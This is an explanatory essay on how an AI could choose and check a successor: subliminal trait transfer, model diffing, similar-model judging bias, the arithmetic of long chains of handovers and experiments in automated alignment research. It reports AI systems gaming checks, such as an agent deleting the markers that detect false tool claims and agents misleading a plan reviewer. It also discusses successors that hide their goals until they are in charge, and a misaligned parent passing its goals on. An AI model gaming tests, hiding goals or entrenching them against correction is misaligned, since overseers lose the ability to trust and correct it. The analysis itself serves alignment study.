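A student starts with both weights, a and b, at 0 and is trained to give the teacher's answer, 1. Standard training adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Here a and b have the same effect, so both rise to 0.5. The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, although its training included nothing about owls.

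More generally, let Δ be a small change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that converts small weight changes into changes in the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs change by JΔ. The student's first training step in imitating them changes its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this change with Δ is a positive multiple of |JΔ|², which can't be negative. The first step therefore never moves the student's weights in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, and usually moves them partly in the same direction.

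This argument covers only small changes and doesn't show how strongly the trait will appear. It also requires the teacher and student to start with the same weights, because otherwise they may have different matrices. It doesn't rule out traits passing between models that start with different weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed that they sometimes can. They trained student models on numbers from teacher models that favoured particular animals, and compared them with controls trained on numbers from ordinary models. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and the typical size of the effect among those students. The first four rows are for Pythia, a family of small models, and the last is for Pythia and OLMo, which has a different design.

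| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

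The effect therefore doesn't require a shared architecture or shared starting weights, but it is much weaker without them. Even models that started with the same weights lost most of the effect if they were later trained on the same data in a different order. A modified copy of the parent would be much more likely to pick up the parent's traits this way than a successor of the same design trained from scratch by the parent.

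Other experiments with larger models found similar gaps. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when a Qwen model that preferred cats generated a million number sequences, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A student from a different model family, Llama, did so in only a few percent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skills can also be passed on. Students that learned from a better teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved at counting letters, but a student from a different model family scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control's 9.3%.

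In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, students learned from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word, rather than only from its finished text. Students with the same base model as the teacher then had no consistent advantage, possibly because these probabilities reveal a preference more directly. In a related experiment, a preference for bears passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, but almost none of it passed when the researchers removed animal names from the training signal.

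*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a student model picks up a teacher's traits from numbers most readily when both are copies of the same model. A teacher's love of owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which affects what it says about owls and, less predictably, which numbers it writes. A student with the same internal organisation can learn to reproduce the numbers by learning the same shift. In a different model, a love of owls may not affect numbers in that way, so learning the numbers doesn't produce the preference.

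Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappeared when all of the student's weights were adjusted, instead of a small set of additional ones being trained. The effect also often disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those in training. However, Tang and colleagues saw the effect in one of their models when they adjusted all the weights.

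Subliminal learning might help a parent pass on its goals, because it can pass on a trait without anyone having to locate it or write it down. Salib argued that copying an objective function, by contrast, may fail to copy the goal a parent actually has. However, most of these experiments tested simple preferences, and nobody has shown that a complicated set of goals would pass on intact. The parent might also pass on flaws it doesn't know it has, and removing every mention of them from the training data might not prevent this.

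### Comparing the internals of two models

Shared starting weights also help the parent find out what has changed. When an AI processes text, its parts produce lists of numbers called activations. If the successor is a modified copy of the parent, the parent can run both models on the same text and subtract one's activations from the other's. Researchers call the search for such differences model diffing. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI compared a model's activations before and after extra training, and identified the subject of that training much more accurately than it could by questioning the model.

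If the two models have different designs, the parent can't simply subtract one model's activations from the other's, because the same position in the two lists of activations may mean completely different things. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a tool that learns a common dictionary for two models. Each entry is a feature, a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The paper's version of the tool divides the dictionary into features that both models share, those found only in the first, and those found only in the second.

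Researchers used a tool to compare the internal features of Llama and Qwen, a Chinese model. They found a feature in Qwen that controlled how closely it followed the Chinese Communist Party's line, and adjusting it changed how much Qwen censored itself. They also found a feature in Llama for claims of American superiority, and strengthening it made Llama assert that superiority. The researchers had not set the tool to look for political bias. A parent AI could use such a tool to find differences between itself and its successor that it would not have thought to look for.

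The parent AI would still have to decide which differences between itself and its successor matter. In tests on artificial data, where Jiralerspong and Bricken knew the right answers, their version of the comparison method found more of the real differences than earlier versions but usually raised more false alarms. A much smarter successor would presumably have many concepts that the parent lacked, and most of them might be harmless. Comparison also can't reveal a flaw that both AIs have, so it may show nothing wrong if the parent is misaligned to humanity and has passed its goals on perfectly.

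Comparison would be easier if capable AIs came to represent the world in the same way whatever their design. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this is happening as models grow, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Much of the evidence comes from scores that measure how similarly two models arrange the same items. For example, both might place "dog" closer to "wolf" than to "teapot".

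Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Wider models have more numbers in each list of activations, which raises some scores even when the models have nothing in common. Deeper models have more layers, so researchers who report only the best-matching pair of layers have more chances to find a good match. Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by shuffling the items so that they no longer corresponded between models. After correcting for chance, they lost most of the evidence that models' overall arrangements of the items were converging, but the models still tended to have similar close neighbours for each item.

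In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that Gröger and colleagues' correction for choosing the best layers could have removed the evidence. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangements converge.

Models that represent a situation in the same way might still have different goals. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that the similarity between language models was concentrated in how they processed their inputs and did not extend to how they reasoned towards an answer. Some of the similarity came from the models' design rather than their training. On one measure, models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). A parent might therefore be able to tell what its successor was thinking about but not what it intended to do.

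### Similar minds as judges

A parent that resembles its successor may understand it more easily, but may also be a biased judge of it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models made the same mistakes, allowing for agreement by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just because both are usually right. The paper's measure removes this effect and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

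Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to mark answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because better models tend to resemble good judges, but the preference remained after they allowed for accuracy. One large Qwen model, for instance, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

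A parent with this bias could overrate a familiar successor. Asking copies of itself for a second opinion might not help, because the copies may make the same mistakes. If each of three judges has a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2³) when their mistakes are independent, but 20% when their mistakes are identical.

A different design might not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. They also found early signs that changing the architecture might not reduce this similarity much. They tested models from early 2025 or before, and measured mistakes on multiple-choice questions rather than in judgments of another AI's goals. But if the trend continues, a capable successor and every capable AI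 the parent could ask to judge it might miss the same things.

### When the successor has a different architecture

A parent that chooses a successor with a different architecture gives up several advantages. It can't start the successor from its own weights, it is less likely to pass on its traits through training data, and it can't directly compare the two AIs' activations. Its knowledge of itself may also be a worse guide to the successor. For example, if it knows what its own activations look like when it lies, it can look for the same pattern in a modified copy, but in a different design it would first have to find out whether a corresponding pattern exists.

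A parent that differs from its successor would be less likely to pass on flaws it doesn't know about, and if the two make different mistakes, it may be better at noticing the successor's. Different strengths may also make the parent a better teacher. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, weaker models labelled examples to train stronger ones, and the stronger models improved most when the two had made different mistakes before the training.

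Whether this is a good trade depends on how much each effect changes the parent's evidence. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a modified copy has an 80% chance of sharing the parent's goals and a 10% chance of being strategic, while for a successor with a new design the chances are 60% and 20%. Passing tests could by itself raise the probability of shared goals to at most 89% for the copy and 75% for the new design.

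Now suppose the parent audits each of them and wrongly accuses 5% of good successors of either kind. Suppose also that it catches only 30% of strategic copies, because they share its blind spots, but 75% of strategic successors with the new design. Finding nothing wrong would then raise the probability that each successor is good to about 0.92. If the unfamiliar design made the audit harder instead, the copy would remain the safer choice. None of these experiments measured both effects together, so the parent would have to estimate them.

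It could also combine the two approaches by making a modified copy of itself and asking an AI with a different design to help inspect the copy. The second AI might notice flaws that the parent and the copy share. The parent would have to consider the second AI's goals too, but it could ask for evidence it can check and wouldn't have to put the second AI in charge.

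## What happens when replacement is repeated

Finding one good successor settles only the first handover. If that successor can build something smarter, it will face the same decision, and so will whatever it builds. The parent's goals survive only if every generation passes them on or a later generation recovers what an earlier one lost. This lowers G, the value of handing over to a successor that shares the parent's goals, because that successor may later hand over to one that doesn't.

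### The case for small steps

Repetition could also make alignment easier. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody has to align an AI far smarter than themselves. People need only build an AI that can do research about as well as a good human researcher and that they can trust to do it. That AI builds a slightly more capable one, which builds another, and so on up to superintelligence. The gap between builder and successor stays small, and the builders' ability to check their successors grows along with the difficulty of checking them.

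In the post's example, developers train an AI on research projects that they can still check and that would take a human expert 12 months. They then ask it to build an AI that they can trust with 24-month projects. This works only if building that second AI is itself a 12-month project. Ten doublings would take the AIs from one-year projects to projects of about a thousand years.

The post suggests two ways for the weaker AI to judge the stronger one. Many copies of the 12-month AI could work together to grade a single 24-month project. They could also set questions whose answers they have and the new AI doesn't, such as forecasting questions about past events. This would let them grade answers they could not have worked out themselves.

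The AI that starts the chain needs only to follow instructions on projects much like those it trained on. It might be able to take over, but to do so it would have to disobey instructions during a familiar kind of work. It doesn't have to be safe in every situation. An AI that people could safely make "god emperor" would have to keep democratic institutions in power even though it could do whatever it liked, and the post accepts that most humans would fail this test.

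Small steps have drawbacks too. The smaller the improvement, the more tests a parent needs to detect it, just as it takes many games to tell that an opponent who wins 51% of them is the stronger player. Smaller steps also mean more handovers, each with its own chance of failure.

### Judgments that nobody at the start could check

A commenter on the post objected that people can check whether an AI cheated on a programming task, for instance by changing the tests, but may not be able to check its alignment research. If the AI changes how its successor learns, people may not be able to tell whether the change makes the successor more obedient or helps it evade oversight.

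The post's author replied with an analogy: if superintelligences were building Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, people could not oversee the work. A slightly weaker superintelligence would oversee it instead, so the overseer would need to be aligned to humanity. Its alignment depends on the AI that trained it, and so on back to an AI whose work people can evaluate.

The commenter agreed that each question leads back to an earlier one, but thought that some alignment would be lost along the way. He also thought alignment might be more like experience with ten thousand awkward cases than a single property that an AI either has or lacks, and that each new kind of work brings new cases. An AI that has learned not to offend users may not know how to oversee another AI that designs medicines. He compared this to computer security, where new features keep adding weaknesses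 as programmers fix the old ones.

Another commenter pointed out that a small increase in capability can still change an AI's outlook. Around human level, an AI may start to ask why it follows instructions and what it could do if it stopped. Its builder would have learned little about this from training simpler AIs.

This answer works best against ordinary mistakes, because an AI can notice when its successor does familiar work badly. It is weaker against a strategic successor, which could do familiar work well until it was in charge of building the next AI.

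### The arithmetic of a long chain

If each handover keeps the goals with probability r, and failures are independent, the goals survive n handovers with probability r^n. The commenter gave 98% as an example of the chance that alignment survives one step. At that rate, the goals are more likely lost than kept after 35 handovers. The probability that they survive 50 handovers is 0.61 if r is 99%, and 0.95 if r is 99.9%.

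A parent that wants its goals to survive n handovers with probability P needs each handover to preserve them with probability r = P^(1/n). Over 50 handovers, r must be about 98.8% to meet the earlier threshold of 0.55 and about 95.5% to meet the threshold of 0.10. Both figures assume that everything the parent values depends on the last generation. If the early generations achieve much of it, a late failure loses less of what the parent values.

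By the same arithmetic, if one large leap has a 50% chance of failure, ten small steps are safer only if each has less than a 6.7% chance of failure.

The chance of failure may also change from one handover to the next. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles each time, the goals survive the first five handovers with probability 0.97 but all ten with probability only 0.28. A good early record would therefore be weak evidence that later handovers will succeed.

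Failures may not be independent either. If an alignment method has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that ruins every handover, and otherwise works perfectly, the goals survive any number of handovers with probability 0.99. But if the flaw affects only very capable AIs, the method will have a perfect record until the chain reaches them.

A generation that still has the parent's goals can also stop if it can't find a successor that meets its own replacement threshold, although it may then lose ground to a rival. If a generation has lost those goals, it has no reason to protect them by stopping.

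### Repairing lost goals

The formula r^n treats every loss as permanent. Suppose instead that a generation with the right goals has a 0.01 chance of producing a successor with the wrong ones, while a generation with the wrong goals has a 0.09 chance of producing a successor with the right ones. If a_n is the probability that generation n has the right goals, then

a_(n+1) = 0.99 × a_n + 0.09 × (1 − a_n).

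In the long run, losses and repairs balance, so 0.01a = 0.09(1 − a), which gives a = 0.90. The table gives the probability that the latest generation has the right goals if the first one did.

| Handovers | 99% reliable, no repair | 99.9% reliable, no repair | 99% reliable, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

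Over a long enough chain, a modest repair rate therefore helps more than a tenfold improvement in reliability, but the repair rate is hard to justify. The same formula implies that a chain whose first generation has the wrong goals will also end up with the right ones 90% of the time. An AI with other goals has a reason to keep them, which is why Salib doubted that a changed AI would agree to be restored from a backup. If generations with the wrong goals never repair themselves and nobody else can repair them, the probability of ending up with the right goals is r^n again.

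Repair therefore has to come from an AI or a person who still cares about the original goals and has the power to act. The parent could keep that power while its successors work, but then it has not fully handed over control, and each new generation will be harder for it to judge. Several AIs of the same generation could watch each other, as long as they don't all drift in the same way. A generation that has drifted only slightly might also still care enough about the original goals to correct itself.

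This last possibility gives a less optimistic result than the table. Suppose each generation with the right goals has a 0.01 chance of producing one that has drifted slightly. A slightly drifted generation has a 0.09 chance of producing one with the right goals, and a 0.01 chance of producing one that no longer wants to recover them. Repair greatly slows the loss of the right goals, but about 4% of chains would still be beyond recovery after 50 handovers, and about 16% after 200.

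### The basin of attraction

Some researchers think that an AI close enough to alignment could move closer by itself, much as a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a small push. They call the region where this happens a basin of attraction. A large enough change in the AI's goals could take it out of this region, as a hard enough push sends the ball over the rim.

A simple model shows why the size of the basin matters. Suppose the distance between an AI's goals and the intended ones starts at zero, and each handover multiplies it by c and then adds a new error of 1. If c = 0.9, each generation corrects a tenth of the drift it inherits, and the distance never exceeds 10. After 50 handovers, the distance reaches 50 if c = 1 and about 1,160 if c = 1.1. An AI might have c below 1 only while the distance is small, in which case one large error could carry the chain out of the basin.

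*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* sets out three conditions for goals to converge on human values:

- The AI must be willing to change its goals, and to go on changing them until they match. It can't use its present goals to decide whether to replace them, because they will always favour themselves.
- It must care about what people want, and not merely know what they want.
- Its changes must bring it closer overall without taking it out of the basin on the way. This is a large research project, so the AI and the people helping it must be capable enough to do it.

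The essay argues that a capable AI could be persuaded to meet these conditions by reflecting on its origins. Evolution gives living things purposes of their own, but a constructed object, such as an AI, takes its purpose from its makers. That purpose is whatever the makers intended, or should have intended if they made a mistake. An AI built by another AI can trace the chain of makers back to the people who started it.

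Under the orthogonality thesis, an AI whose goal is to calculate pi could accept every step of this argument and go on calculating pi. The essay acknowledges this problem in its second condition, which only an approximately aligned AI would meet. The argument is therefore a reason to think a basin of attraction exists, but nobody knows how wide it is.

It also matters whose goals the successors correct themselves towards. If a parent is misaligned with humanity and its successors correct themselves towards what the original human designers wanted, people benefit at the parent's expense. A parent that wanted its own goals to survive would need successors that corrected themselves towards those goals.

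### Small errors in choosing a successor

Even a successor with exactly the right goals can start a line of successors that fails. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent able to rewrite itself at any time keeps its goals if it always chooses the best option and judges each change by its present goals. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) then studied what happens if such an agent is slightly imperfect.

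In their model, an agent gains between 0 and 1 units of value per step and discounts later gains. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a unit gained one step later is worth 0.9 units now, and the most the agent can expect in total is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Now let the agent settle for choices up to ε = 0.01 worse than the best one. A change that will cost it L units at step t seems to cost only γ^(t−1) × L at the start, so it may accept the change if this is no more than ε. Its loss at step t can therefore be as large as

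L = ε/γ^(t−1),

up to the maximum of 10. This is 0.01 at the first step and about 1.7 at step 50. By step 67, the agent can lose everything.

Losses from other imperfections don't grow like this. An agent that always chooses the best option according to a slightly wrong utility function can lose about 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2 units in this example, however long it runs, because it never accepts a change that looks bad by its own nearly correct goals. Tětek and colleagues found that losses from slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong discount factor don't grow over time either.

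The growing loss is a worst case, and the model includes nobody who could correct the agent. But the possibility gives the parent a reason to examine how its successor would choose the next one, as well as what that successor wants. An AI that heavily discounts the distant future could make a series of choices that each look almost perfect but together ruin the chain of successors.

### Experiments with chains and self-improvement

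In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one and outperforms it. They trained GPT-4 on a weaker model's imperfect answers and compared it with GPT-4 trained on correct answers. When the weaker model was about as capable as GPT-2 and the training method encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. They also tried a chain in which each model trained a slightly larger one. This helped with chess puzzles but much less with other tasks.

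*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) analyses chains of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The paper estimates how often oversight would succeed in four games across a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger of two chess players scores about 0.91 per game. The success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game about detecting liars), 10.0% in finding hidden weaknesses in code, and 9.4% in a wartime strategy game. These rates are far below the 98% in the commenter's example, and they fell further when the overseen systems were stronger.

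A system can also build its own successors and keep the ones that do well on tests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a coding agent edits its own code and tests the new versions on programming tasks. Its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on one set of tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another. The language model inside the agent did not change, so these gains came from better code around it. When the researchers asked the system to stop falsely claiming to have used software tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect such claims.

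Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, in a 2026 post on a University of Cambridge website, argue that a self-improving agent can get only as good as the test that scores it, because once every candidate does well, the test no longer shows which is best. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore improves the evaluators as well as the agents. It keeps the evaluators fixed for a while so that scores remain comparable, then replaces an evaluator only if a new one does better on examples with known answers. After a replacement, it erases the scores the old evaluator gave.

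This helped most with writing research papers, which have no simple test of quality. Four AI reviewers accepted, on average, 40.5% of the best writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for a writer that evolved under fixed evaluators. The gains were smaller for mathematical proofs. The best version scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system, but the human-designed system wrote more proofs that earned full marks.

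The examples with known answers stop the evaluators from drifting, but Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the examples also limit what the evaluators can learn to measure. A parent could collect such examples for programming or mathematics. To do the same for goals, it would need successors whose goals it already knew, and those might be much less capable than the ones it wanted to judge.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure drift directly in *SAHOO*. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, improve its work on 189 tasks over up to 20 cycles. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical patterns of the model's answers. The average quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 for code and from 0.689 to 0.805 for mathematics, with no violations of the rules they set. For truthfulness, the score rose only from 0.678 to 0.704, and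 they counted 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications.

The paper also reports that early improvements caused little drift and later ones caused more, although average drift stayed below the limit it set. But the index measures only answers, so it could miss a change in goals if a strategic successor kept its answers steady. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the share of tasks that stopped improving before the limit on cycles as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and the number of tasks used to set the drift limits as both 6 and 18.

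### How much of AI development AI now does

These experiments changed small systems, but AI companies also use AI to build their main models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that in fifteen months AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in a standard test to reproducing nearly all of them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Such a company has an incentive to let AI do more of the checking too.

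Human supervision could then become a formality. Conitzer worries that people who no longer understand the process might let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge who hesitates to grant bail after seeing that a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people may find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI's opinion of an even more capable successor.

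### AIs that research alignment

In a chain of small steps, each generation has to do alignment research on the next. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well current AIs can do this. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents were given ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, and tried to improve the model's score on several tests. The agent was not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

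The agents' best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour on tests they had not worked on, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat their best ideas on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, which gave the agents more chances to get lucky.

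A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In other cases, agents imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the flagged methods became a final result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

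One experiment resembled a model aligning a slightly smarter successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's alignment score to 65% using only about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released scored 72%.

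This is good evidence that an AI can correct known faults in a somewhat stronger one, but weaker evidence that the stronger model had the intended goals. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, the audit covered only ten known problems, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that the agents have no test to improve on when a failure is unknown or very rare. They also expect progress on alignment to slow when failures appear only after days of work, while feedback on capability may remain easier to get.

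### Errors that pass from one generation to the next

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of honest AIs could still fail. In the paper's scenario, Agent N and human researchers estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is secretly pursuing other goals. If the estimate is low enough, they deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to judge Agent N+2. An estimate can look convincing but be badly wrong, even if nobody is trying to deceive.

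Much of alignment research involves judgments that people are systematically bad at making or checking, such as how far a test in an artificial setting predicts behaviour in a real one. Training an AI to win human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. In physics, later experiments usually expose the mistakes people miss, but in alignment such a mistake might come to light only when a misaligned AI is deployed.

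Evidence can also mislead when its sources share an assumption. Suppose the parent initially estimates a 50% probability that the successor is strategic, and then ten studies all give reassuring results. If each study is half as likely to give a reassuring result when the successor is strategic as when it isn't, and the results are independent, the parent's estimate should fall to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on a false assumption and would have been reassuring either way, the estimate should fall only to about 9%, and more studies with the same assumption would hardly reduce it further.

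AIs are especially prone to this because copies share weights, training data and habits of thought. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing oversight methods, including debate, don't yet have a good way to combine evidence whose errors are related. Overconfidence also builds up over a chain of handovers. If every generation believes its handover is 99.9% reliable when the true figure is 99%, the parent will expect a 95% chance that its goals survive 50 handovers, but the actual chance is 61%.

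Conitzer raises a more basic problem with leaving alignment to AI. If people build an AI to do all further alignment research and then play no part, building that AI is their last alignment work. From then on, the whole process is either aligned to humanity or not. He allows one possible exception, in which the AI faithfully simulates people and so continues to consult them. But an imperfect simulation would rely on a learned model of people, and an attempt at alignment would already include that kind of model.

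When a parent AI hands over completely, its successor may understand alignment far better and correct many of the parent's mistakes, but only if it wants to. The parent has to establish that it does before giving up control. Under the small-steps argument, somebody still has to align the first AI in the chain, but that AI's abilities can be modest enough for its makers to check it. A parent can take advantage of small steps by keeping the power to reject or repair the first few generations for as long as it can still judge them.
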